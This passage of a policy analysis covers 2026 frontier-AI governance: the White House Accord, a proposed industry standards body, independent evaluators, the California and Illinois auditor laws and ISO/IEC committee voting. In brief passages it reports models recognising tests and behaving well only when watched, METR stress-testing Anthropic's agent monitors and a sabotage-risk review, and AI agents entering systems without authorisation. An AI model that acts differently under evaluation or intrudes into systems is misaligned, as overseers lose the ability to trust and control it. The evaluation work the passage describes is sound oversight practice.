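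Even with this support, FINRA has a mixed record. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA can also label high-risk firms as "restricted". It applied the label to no one in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it has some interest in finding fault, but Bennett ran the enforcement he criticises. FINRA also has far stronger powers than anything the AI companies have planned.

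### The White House Accord

Five days after The Information described the Authority, most of the largest American developers signed a separate agreement with the president. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, is a single page signed by Trump and by executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft, a founder of the Frontier Model Forum, is not among the signatories that Mondaq lists. The Accord commits each company to four layers of control:

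1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and the possibility that a model enters other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the reports from the internal team and the auditor.

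The Accord has no legal force, though Trump described it as "morally binding". It sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It also does not define who counts as an independent auditor or require companies to publish the results. According to the text, though, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. This is surprising for Meta, because ETV Bharat had reported four days earlier that Zuckerberg was rejecting industry-wide coordination on safety standards. The wording is probably loose enough to suit both sides, since a company can attend every meeting without accepting a common rule. It is unclear whether the Standards Authority would take over this work or two sets of industry standards would develop side by side.

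Trump's AI task force met the Accord's signatories on 3 December, and the White House announced the deadlines they had agreed, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. It must have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the same date. The order is odd, because the auditors may start work a month before the companies need to have standards in place. Because the standards are internal, six companies could meet the deadline with six different documents, and an auditor could approve each company's controls against a standard the company wrote itself.

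The Accord may be easier to enforce than it looks. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that gives it qualified support, notes that the Federal Trade Commission could act against companies that break public promises. The commission usually does so on the ground that a company has deceived consumers. This threat should work best for specific promises, such as hiring an auditor by 31 December. A promise of "robust" controls is much harder to test, and Cato asks which agency or document would decide whether controls are robust. It also worries that the Accord leaves the government's powers undefined, so officials could punish a company with little justification.

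### Speed and expertise

One argument for self-regulation is that an industry body can update its tests without waiting for a legislature. The EU's code took about ten months to draft, and another year passed before the Commission could enforce the underlying duties. Hassabis wanted his body to revise its tests every quarter at first and to drop those that had become too easy, and Cato praises the Accord for similar flexibility. Companies also employ most of the people who know how to test a frontier model. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does such testing, but some members of the companies' working group doubt that it has the resources to test increasingly complex models. Its director resigned in July after about three months in the post.

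A joint standard could also make caution less commercially risky, since a company that delays a model alone may lose customers to one that does not. El Balad's *أوبن إيه آي" و"أنثروبيك" تدعوان إلى وضع ضوابط لتطوير نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said in their statements of 30 November that they had taken expensive voluntary steps to slow down and wanted common standards so that others would do the same. This is a good reason for a shared rule but a weak one for making it voluntary, because companies that do not want to slow down are the most likely to stay out.

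So far the Authority has not shown the promised speed. Almost five months after Hassabis's essay, it had published no rules. This is hardly a fair test, because the Authority does not yet exist and part of the delay came from Washington. But the companies could have published a common format for incident reports, for example, without anyone's permission, and the summer's incidents had given them a reason to do so.

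Some supporters of the idea object to leaving it voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now directs research at the safety non-profit LawZero, told Kahn that he understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. His position was no more radical than what Hassabis had already implied. The September plan, as reported, has no such roadmap.

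### Who would write the rules

Some critics of the companies' role expect the rules to be too weak. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a set of minimum requirements from an American advocacy group, accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules but says that those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write them. A draft bill that Anthropic shared privately with lawmakers gives this fear some support. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the leaked text would have overridden state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, let companies pay their own evaluators, and made the conditions for blocking a dangerous model so strict that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. Anthropic had publicly asked for stronger rules than these, and it promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

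Others expect the rules to be too expensive. Sacks, who had been open to Hassabis's idea in July, dismissed Amodei's legislative plan on 30 November as "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can afford fixed costs that small ones cannot. His objection applies less to an industry body that exempts every model below the frontier, as Hassabis proposed. But the body would choose the benchmarks that define the frontier. If its founders controlled that choice, they could set the threshold just low enough to include a growing competitor, or leave out a test on which their own models do badly.

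Another obstacle is American competition law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Joint technical standards are usually acceptable because they can help buyers and still leave firms free to compete. An agreement among three leading sellers to delay their products looks more like a restriction of supply, and Hassabis's proposal included coordinating a slowdown. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. As a rival, he has an interest in saying so, but the legal risk is real. Government oversight would reduce it. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws did not apply to the exchange's fixed commission rates because the SEC had authority over them. A Standards Authority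 with no agency above it could hardly use that defence.

The most detailed attempt to deal with these problems is *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), a design paper from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Its authors include a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and a former chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute. They compare a company-funded evaluator with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose income came from the firms whose securities they rated. They do not think public seats on the board are a sufficient remedy, because public members can develop conflicts of interest too.

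They would instead divide the work into three parts and fund each differently. Deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean would involve no industry money. Companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations, for example the research organisation RAND working with a civil liberties group. Companies would commit both money and access to their models for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

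This design handles the conflict of interest better than FINRA's does, because it separates the people who define a pass from the companies that want one. Its weak point is funding, since the paper calls for "neutral, non-industry money" to write the standards but does not name a source. Congress could provide the money, but its slowness is what made self-regulation attractive. The paper also warns that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. It therefore recommends certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring, and describing any early results as provisional, whereas Hassabis would require each model to pass a test before release. The paper was written in response to the July proposal, when a body reporting to the SEC seemed likely. It argues that industry cannot supply its own neutral convener, but under the September plan, as reported, industry would supply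 the convener.

### Other governments and smaller developers

Other governments have no reported place in the Standards Authority. The American proposals mostly treat them as later adopters of rules written by the United States, and OpenAI's is the most explicit about this. *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which OpenAI published on 2 June 2026, argues that the United States is well placed to help shape global governance because its government has classified intelligence, expertise in weapons and cyber defence, and the ability to coordinate with international partners. The blueprint proposes strengthening CAISI and writing recent state laws into a federal law that would then override the states, according to a summary by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). In September OpenAI also asked the US government to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves,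 as Stan notes.

OpenAI's argument is good for tests that depend on secret intelligence about weapons, since few other governments could design them. It is weaker on how much risk is acceptable and who must be told about an incident, because people in other countries also bear the consequences.

An American standard could spread even if no foreign government helped write it. Hassabis would test frontier models from any country if their developers wanted to sell them in the United States. Kahn compares this with medicines, where many national regulators rely heavily on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration. Relying on American tests would save a small country the cost of running its own, but its officials would depend on results they could not check. The comparison also assumes that the testing body is a trusted public agency. Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments, such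 as those of the United Kingdom and South Korea, to be reluctant to accept an American body that industry pays for, so they recommend reserving seats for allied governments and public interest groups from the start. They do not say which allies, and a few reserved seats could easily go to the largest. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out that China is even less likely to follow an American body. A model that a state built for its own military would also never have to pass a test for the American market.

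Some governments are planning their own rules without waiting for a seat on the Standards Authority. On 10 November 2026 Australia announced plans for mandatory rules for every frontier company that wants to operate there, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce the rules with help from the country's AI safety institute. On the same day the government released the recommendations of its review of the OpenAI agent that had entered a government health website. The plan has no draft bill, threshold or starting date yet, but it would give Australia the power to punish companies, which the Standards Authority does not have, according to reports so far.

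Smaller developers have been offered little more than exemption. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the Authority's first round of evaluations, though its standards could apply to them once their models crossed the threshold. Hassabis would give open-source developers a voice on the board, but it is not known whether the Authority will. The Accord has a similar gap. Cato observes that companies outside the negotiations had no say in rules that may eventually govern them, since courts could come to treat the Accord as the industry's normal standard of care. A developer in Toronto or Singapore could then be held to a standard it did not sign or help write.

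## Independent evaluators and the audit laws of California and Illinois

The six companies that promised in the White House Accord to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator have few to choose from. CNBC (2026) describes a field of mostly small organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, along with larger accounting and consulting firms such as Accenture. None has legal authority over a developer, but their methods have begun to influence what developers test and report. In 2026, California and Illinois passed laws that give auditors an official role.

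### How a private test becomes expected practice

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies the risk that people will lose control of AI systems. Its influence starts with what it chooses to measure. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out work on capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring, meant to inform companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risk. METR also hoped to advise companies on their safety policies.

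Getting access is harder because the developer has to agree to it. Judging by the projects listed in its *Featured Research*, METR seems to have won Anthropic's trust in stages. In October 2025 it published a review of a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. In March 2026 it reviewed a similar report on one model, Claude Opus 4.6, and then tried to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In May it published a broader Frontier Risk Report.

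Greater access allowed METR to make a stronger claim. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the Frontier Risk Report could put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR used this result to argue for assessing a whole company at regular intervals, which it thinks is much more promising than developers' usual practice of assessing one model at its public release. The summer's incidents support this view because they happened during testing.

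An evaluator's method can then become part of official rules. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks. SB 813, the state's new law on verifiers, goes further by directing officials to consider standards and best practices that AI auditors have published, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A company could therefore adopt a test from an evaluator's website, and the state could then include it in its criteria, without any legislature voting on it. METR's regular assessment has not become part of official rules. The annual audit in Illinois has similar timing, but it checks whether a company has kept to its safety framework, while METR estimated how dangerous the company's AI was.

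The tests are still immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies loss of control, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, added that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of interacting agents. This is a good reason to keep particular tests out of statutes, where they would be hard to replace.

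### The pledges to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, so they could follow a model through development instead of receiving it shortly before release.

That month, Anthropic said it would bring in employees of Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, which it justified by the urgency of the task. It was also talking to METR and other non-profits that planned to fund their own trials of "elements" of embedded evaluation. In the same post, which CNBC quotes, Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

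OpenAI took longer, saying on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks. By then it was in a public dispute with three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, whom it had dismissed the week before. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

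Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him orally it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. In a joint letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

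OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In their statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they described a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter covered. They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI does not dismiss anyone for doing so. They agreed with the letter that the whole industry must preserve people's ability to monitor what advanced models are doing, and they repeated the commitment to embed assessors.

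Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has kept the details private and the researchers are describing conversations that left no written record. Either account points to a problem for embedded evaluation. If the researchers are right, a company can punish the employees evaluators depend on for information. If OpenAI is right, staff who worked closely with evaluators mishandled confidential material, and more such cases are likely as companies admit more outside evaluators. A written agreement on what employees may share, signed before the work starts, would help in either case.

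### Access, pay and publication

Evaluators and developers have not agreed on how much access to a model outsiders should have. According to againstmoloch, in *AI Radar #28*, Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) argue that some evaluators need deeper access because models have become very good at recognising a test. They want evaluators to receive at least the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Without it, an evaluator may not notice that a model is behaving well only because it has recognised the test.

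Secrecy can also protect the evaluator, since a developer that knows the questions could train its model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI and Google tested Google's Gemini model without revealing the questions to Google. Both sides first approved the code that would run the test. AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's model then went into an enclave, a sealed part of a computer system, where special hardware could prove that only the approved code was running. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers. The setup kept the questions hidden from Google and the model's internal values hidden from AVERI. But the results went to Google in confidence, and neither side published a safety score for Gemini, so the public learned only that the method worked.

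METR has the strictest policy on pay. It takes no money from developers for this work, although it accepts free access and computing credits. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI and ran on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A supposedly unpaid evaluator can therefore depend heavily on the company it is investigating, though this doesn't show that METR's findings were wrong.

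METR can afford to refuse fees because donors support it. By August it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But it has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and the OpenAI investigation occupied two of them and a contractor. Donations on this scale would probably not pay for annual audits of every large developer, and they could shrink if donors lost interest.

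### California's two auditor laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, and SB 813 creates a higher, optional grade called the independent verification organisation. Both laws concern audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor might check whether a developer has a working procedure for reporting the incidents that SB 53 covers, which is a narrower task than deciding whether its model is safe.

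From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit in California without registering, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Applicants give the state's Government Operations Agency their contact details, any accreditations, a list of the laws they audit under and a written procedure that refers to recognised standards. Registration looks more like a filing than an examination, but the rules that follow it are stricter. An auditor must refuse work where a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It may not assess its own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client company in the previous twelve months. Each report must state the audit's limits and whether the company followed its own internal safety standards.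 The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

To become a verification organisation under SB 813, an auditor must convince the same agency that it can assess the risks of an AI system and choose suitable ways to measure them. Individuals, partnerships, universities, non-profits and companies may apply. The act does not restrict applicants to Americans, so a university laboratory in Singapore could in principle apply, unless the agency adds a residence condition. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so the auditors the state approves design much of the audit themselves. The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and write procedures for suspending a verifier that has a conflict of interest or poor cyber security.

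SB 813 gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its requirements, but an order Newsom issued on 18 September moved this deadline up to 1 May 2027. He also asked for advice by 16 November 2026 on placing verifiers inside frontier companies, which would bring the September pledges closer to state policy.

California does not require developers to hire a verifier, but hiring one gives a company some help in court. If someone sues over harm from the company's AI, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The clause does not require the company to have passed. A judge could still look at the findings, and a report full of problems that the company ignored might help the person suing.

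The original bill would have given companies much more. The 2025 version proposed "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", private bodies that could certify AI models. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces official summaries of the successive versions. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's source as Fathom, a policy non-profit that favours licensed private verifiers.

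| | 2025 version | Signed act |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the private body | Attorney general, for renewable three-year periods | Government Operations Agency, with no fixed period |
| What it applies | Its own plan for reducing risk, subject to state minimum requirements | Methods it proposes, subject to state criteria |
| Power over a model | Certifies it and can withdraw the certificate | None |
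| Benefit to the developer in a lawsuit | Court presumes reasonable care unless the other side disproves it | Court may take the audit into account |

The presumption of reasonable care would have given developers a strong incentive to seek certification. It would also have made it harder for an injured person to win a lawsuit because a private body had judged the developer favourably. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that a state Senate committee held the bill back in May 2025. The bill returned in January 2026 without the presumption. A later version would have had a new state commission publish minimum standards and more advanced ones, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the bill passed without the commission. The signed act is fairer to people who sue, but it offers developers so little that those with the most to hide have no reason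 to volunteer.

### One developer's year under the Illinois law

Illinois requires an annual audit. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, applies its heaviest duties to companies that train models above the same computing threshold as California's SB 53 and have annual revenue above $500 million. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough for its law to apply. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) explains that analysts expect about 30 models to exceed the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and that the act covers any developer whose models people in Illinois can use. A company in Toronto or Abu Dhabi could therefore need an auditor too.

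Suppose a Canadian developer called Northwater, with revenue of $900 million, trains a model above the threshold. The example is invented, but the duties and dates come from National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). During 2027 Northwater must file a statement of its ownership and contacts, and it may not make materially false claims about catastrophic risk. The main duties begin on 1 January 2028. Northwater publishes a safety framework, which must cover subjects such as risk thresholds, cyber security and the use of third-party evaluators. The company promises that an outside laboratory will have four weeks to test each new model and that a safety committee will approve every release.

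In April, Northwater releases a model and publishes a transparency report with a summary of its risk assessment. In June, it changes its risk thresholds, so it has 30 days to publish the new framework. In August, one of its agents breaks into another company's server. If Northwater judges this to be a critical safety incident, it must tell the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

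The auditor arrives in the autumn and compares the framework with the company's records. The auditor finds that the committee approved the April release, but that the outside laboratory had the model for nine days instead of four weeks. Northwater sends the full report to the emergency agency and the attorney general, and the public gets a redacted summary. The attorney general, who alone can bring a civil case under the act, then has to decide whether to bring one over the missing nineteen days.

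If Northwater's framework had promised the laboratory only "appropriate time", nine days might have been enough. Like the Accord, the act lets a company write the standard for its own audit, which gives companies a reason to make vague promises unless state officials or customers insist on precise ones. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, made the opposite complaint during the debate, that the act would make private auditors reach "highly subjective" conclusions. Both complaints arise because there is no agreed technical standard against which an auditor could measure the framework itself.

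Northwater might need only one audit for both states, because SB 813 directs California's agency to accept, where practicable, audits that a company has already commissioned under similar rules.

### When the company pays its examiner

Developers can generally choose their own evaluators, and they often pay them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the main concern is what happens after an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" An auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be. That incentive is stronger in a field with only a few large clients, because losing one could cost an evaluator much of its income.

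Under SB 813, a verifier may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the payment may not depend on the result. This stops a company from paying extra for a pass, though the company can still hire a different verifier the following year.

Funding disclosures would help outsiders notice when a verifier depends financially on a developer. California will require verifiers to report changes in their funding that affect their independence, and a bill before the Virginia General Assembly would require verifiers there to report their funding sources and revenue. If a verifier earned most of its income from one developer, readers could treat its reports with caution, but they would still have no better report to turn to.

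Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes that government set the safety outcomes and license verifiers, which would compete to assess whether companies achieve them. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says that without government oversight verifiers might start "rubber-stamping" to keep their clients happy. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that Fathom helped to draft, includes such verifiers, and OpenAI supports that provision. The threat of losing a licence would give a verifier a reason to be honest that does not depend on its client. But competition could undo some of the benefit, because verifiers might compete by being lenient as easily as by being thorough. The regulator would have to recheck some of their work to find out which they were doing.

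Anthropic is paying Accenture itself for now but says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The simplest version would be a levy on all large developers, which would break the link between a company's fee and the report on that company. It would work best if a public body also assigned the evaluators, since a company that no longer pays its evaluator directly could still choose one it expects to be lenient. Developers would probably object to giving an evaluator they didn't choose access to their most valuable secrets, but the trial with Gemini suggests that they can withhold some of those secrets without preventing the evaluation.

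## Formal standards committees and the votes of small countries

Formal standards committees write the kind of agreed technical standard that auditors in Illinois lack, and they give every participating country a vote. The main one for AI is SC 42 (in full, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42), which belongs jointly to two Geneva organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

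The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in Britain. A body can join as a participating member, which must vote and contribute to the work, or as an observer, which may attend meetings and comment. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, runs the committee's secretariat, according to ISO.

### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure in the 21st edition of their *Directives, Part 1*. This edition has applied since 5 October 2026, when it replaced several separate rulebooks, as ISO (2026) had told its committees in May. A new standard normally goes through six stages:

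1. **Proposal.** A national body suggests a subject, supplies an outline or first draft and nominates a project leader. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must agree to the project. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of them must also promise experts.
2. **Working draft.** The experts write the text in a working group and continue until they reach consensus.
3. **Committee draft.** Members comment for 8 to 16 weeks. The chair then decides whether they have reached consensus, which means general agreement without "sustained opposition" from an important part of the interests concerned. An objector has a right to a hearing but no veto.
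4. **National ballot.** Every national body in ISO and IEC may vote on the draft over 12 weeks, including those that never joined SC 42.
5. **Final draft.** If the working group makes technical changes after the ballot, there is normally a second vote on the result. A draft that needs no such changes goes straight to publication.
6. **Publication.** ISO and IEC correct any remaining errors and publish the standard within six weeks.

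A project that has not reached the final approval stage after 36 months lapses automatically, though a full standard can get one extension of up to a year. This limit is new and fairly strict for ISO, but a frontier developer could still release several generations of models in that time.

### How many countries can stop a text

To pass the national ballot, a draft needs at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be against it. The count excludes abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical comments.

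Suppose 30 participating members vote and nobody else does. If 22 are in favour and 8 against, the draft passes the first test, with 73 percent in favour, but fails the second, with 27 percent against. Eight countries of any size can therefore stop a text that the other 22 support, even if those 22 include the United States, China and Germany.

Countries that did none of the work can also stop a text, since the second test covers all votes. If all 30 participating members voted in favour and eleven other countries voted against, the opponents would have 27 percent of the votes and the draft would fail. This seems unlikely to be common, as each of the eleven would have to study a subject it had chosen not to follow and explain its technical objections.

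A draft that fails is not necessarily dead. The committee can revise it and hold another vote, or publish it as a Technical Specification, a less formal document that ISO and IEC use for subjects still under development. A third kind of document, the Publicly Available Specification, meets an urgent market need and may simply adopt a text that an outside organisation has already published. Both can contain requirements, as a full standard does, but they are easier to approve. With 30 votes cast, all by participating members, the numbers are:

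| Type of document | Votes needed in favour | Votes against that stop it |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | 23 | 8 |
| Technical Specification | 20 | 11 |
| Publicly Available Specification | 16 | 15 |

A committee can choose one of the two easier forms from the start. Most of AI safety is clearly "still under development", so eight votes may not be enough for small countries to block the texts they care about most.

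### How companies and campaigners take part

Companies have no vote in SC 42. Their employees usually take part through a national body, which forms a committee of local experts to decide the country's position and can appoint some of them to the international working groups. In those groups, the experts act in a personal capacity and do not officially represent the country that sent them.

A multinational can take part through any country where it has suitable staff. In a 2024 review of the experts it had sent to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the Bureau of Indian Standards listed an employee of Intel's Indian arm and one from the Indian software company Infosys as project editors. In the same year, an SC 42 proposal for guidance on the quality of generative AI output listed a project leader with an address at the Indian branch of ABB, a Swiss engineering group. This gives India expertise that its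 standards body would struggle to pay for, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a comment from one of these experts reflects India's interests or the employer's.

Campaign groups can also join national committees or apply for liaison status, which requires approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote. An organisation in the highest liaison category can attend meetings, propose new standards and send experts, who can lead projects. It has no vote, but the committee must treat its comments like those of a country. To qualify, it must be a non-profit with members worldwide or across a broad region. According to ISO's list of June 2026, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the Partnership on AI and the benchmark consortium MLCommons have this status. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law has a lower status that admits it to only one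 working group. The Frontier Model Forum is not on the list, although its member companies can take part in the committee's work through ANSI or another national body.

### Europe's weighted votes and late standards

The European Union has a separate process for setting AI standards, which gives large countries more weight. Two European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Kroet notes that the two organisations consist of 34 national bodies. Norway's is one of them, so Norway can vote on these standards even though it is only an observer on the EU's AI Board. But CEN and CENELEC weight votes by country size when deciding whether to adopt a standard, so eight small countries that could block a text in SC 42 would have little chance of doing so in Europe.

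The outcome also matters more for a European standard. If a company follows one that the European Commission has accepted and listed in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that it complies with the matching part of the AI Act. An SC 42 standard has no such effect unless a law or contract gives it one.

The Commission wanted the European standards by August 2025, but that April CEN and CENELEC said the work would extend into 2026. According to slides in a Council of the EU document, the work was delayed because the standards were complex and the first of their kind, agreement among so many interests took time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, adds that the organisations had limited resources and a tight timetable from the start. The slides projected the first standards for the second half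 of 2026. The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply that August, so companies would already have needed the standards by then. The EU has since postponed those duties.

The delay led CEN and CENELEC to shorten their procedure. In September 2025 their technical board put off any new project that the Commission had not requested, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In October it allowed JTC 21 to skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier public enquiry had gone well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee would then address the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. The board also had small groups of selected experts finish delayed drafts, and several key participants objected, as MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is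 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports.

CEN and CENELEC called these measures exceptional and temporary, and they had good reason to hurry. But the measures probably disadvantage small countries more than large ones. A country with few experts and little voting weight depends on persuading others through its comments, and comments deferred to the next edition do not affect the rules that companies follow in the meantime.

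The first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, was approved in June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a set of requirements for an organisation's quality management system, the procedures it uses to control its own work. ANEC, which represents European consumers in standards work, contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Digital Policy Alert records that the standard became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision to accept it.

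### Who does the writing

Countries can stop a text by voting against it, but its drafters decide what the other countries have to react to. The country that proposes a standard nominates the project leader, who manages the drafting and usually leads the discussion. Since October 2026, a committee may also appoint a separate editor for each project, who has to follow the group's instructions. The convenor, who heads the working group, serves a term of up to three years and can be reappointed without limit. All of them must set aside their national positions. Even so, a person who prepares the agenda and summarizes long arguments has many small chances to shape the result, often without meaning to.

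Disputes rarely last until a formal vote. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 7th and 11th October 2024* (2024), the record of a plenary meeting in Versailles, notes that members passed the resolutions unanimously unless otherwise stated. One of them created a joint group to write guidance for schemes that certify AI systems, a subject with obvious commercial consequences. Members may have been unanimous because everyone was content, or because the countries with doubts had nobody in the room who knew the subject well enough to object.

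There are few published figures on attendance. SC 42 had 31 participating members and 16 observers in December 2020, according to an archived ISO page. The hosts of the April 2026 plenary expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts, or about seven experts per body. The number must differ widely between countries, but the published figures do not break it down.

Europe publishes even less about the individuals. Corporate Europe Observatory, which had also investigated the drafting of the EU's code, complained to the European Ombudsman that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It asked the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and to make consultants name their clients. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it held no documents showing whom the experts worked for. Seven of its officials were registered to follow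 JTC 21 but had no vote. The complaint may well be right, since large companies can most easily spare staff for unpaid drafting, but neither side has published the figures that would settle it. Outsiders can't easily check, because drafts in progress are confidential and ETUC tells interested readers to contact their national standards body.

ISO and IEC do not pay experts, so an employer or a government has to cover their time and travel. SC 42 holds a week-long plenary twice a year, and its working groups meet in between. Some volunteers drop out. The Indian review records that one nominee from Tata Consultancy Services, a large software company, said they intended to contribute and then stopped responding. A participating member that misses a required ballot, or that skips two meetings in a row and has no experts at work, gets a reminder and can lose its status. A country that consistently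 lacks the expertise to vote may also choose to become an observer.

A small country gets the most from its equal vote by following a few texts closely. It can choose a subject early, persuade four other countries to send experts, and do much of the drafting itself. If it tried to follow everything, it would end up voting on drafts its officials had barely read.

### Singapore and the testing of generative AI

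Singapore seems to have made such a choice. SC 42 is developing a series of documents on testing AI, numbered 42119, and part 8 covers systems that produce text from a written prompt. Two government agencies, IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, announced in *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) that the country had put part 8 forward. The announcement came on 20 April, the opening day of an SC 42 plenary hosted by Singapore, the first in South-East Asia.

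The project was older than the announcement implied. Voting on the proposal had closed by 10 June 2025, according to the stage code in the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. DIN's German project page, *Artificial intelligence*, dates the start of work to 12 September 2025 and assigns the project to a group that SC 42 shares with the committee on software engineering. In June 2026 ISO still listed it at the earliest drafting stage.

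The agencies also called the text an "international standard", but ISO classes it as a Technical Specification. It will therefore need only the two-thirds majority, and with 30 votes cast, eleven countries would have to vote against it to block it. That helps Singapore, which wants the text to pass. A specification carries less prestige than a full standard, but a company can follow either one.

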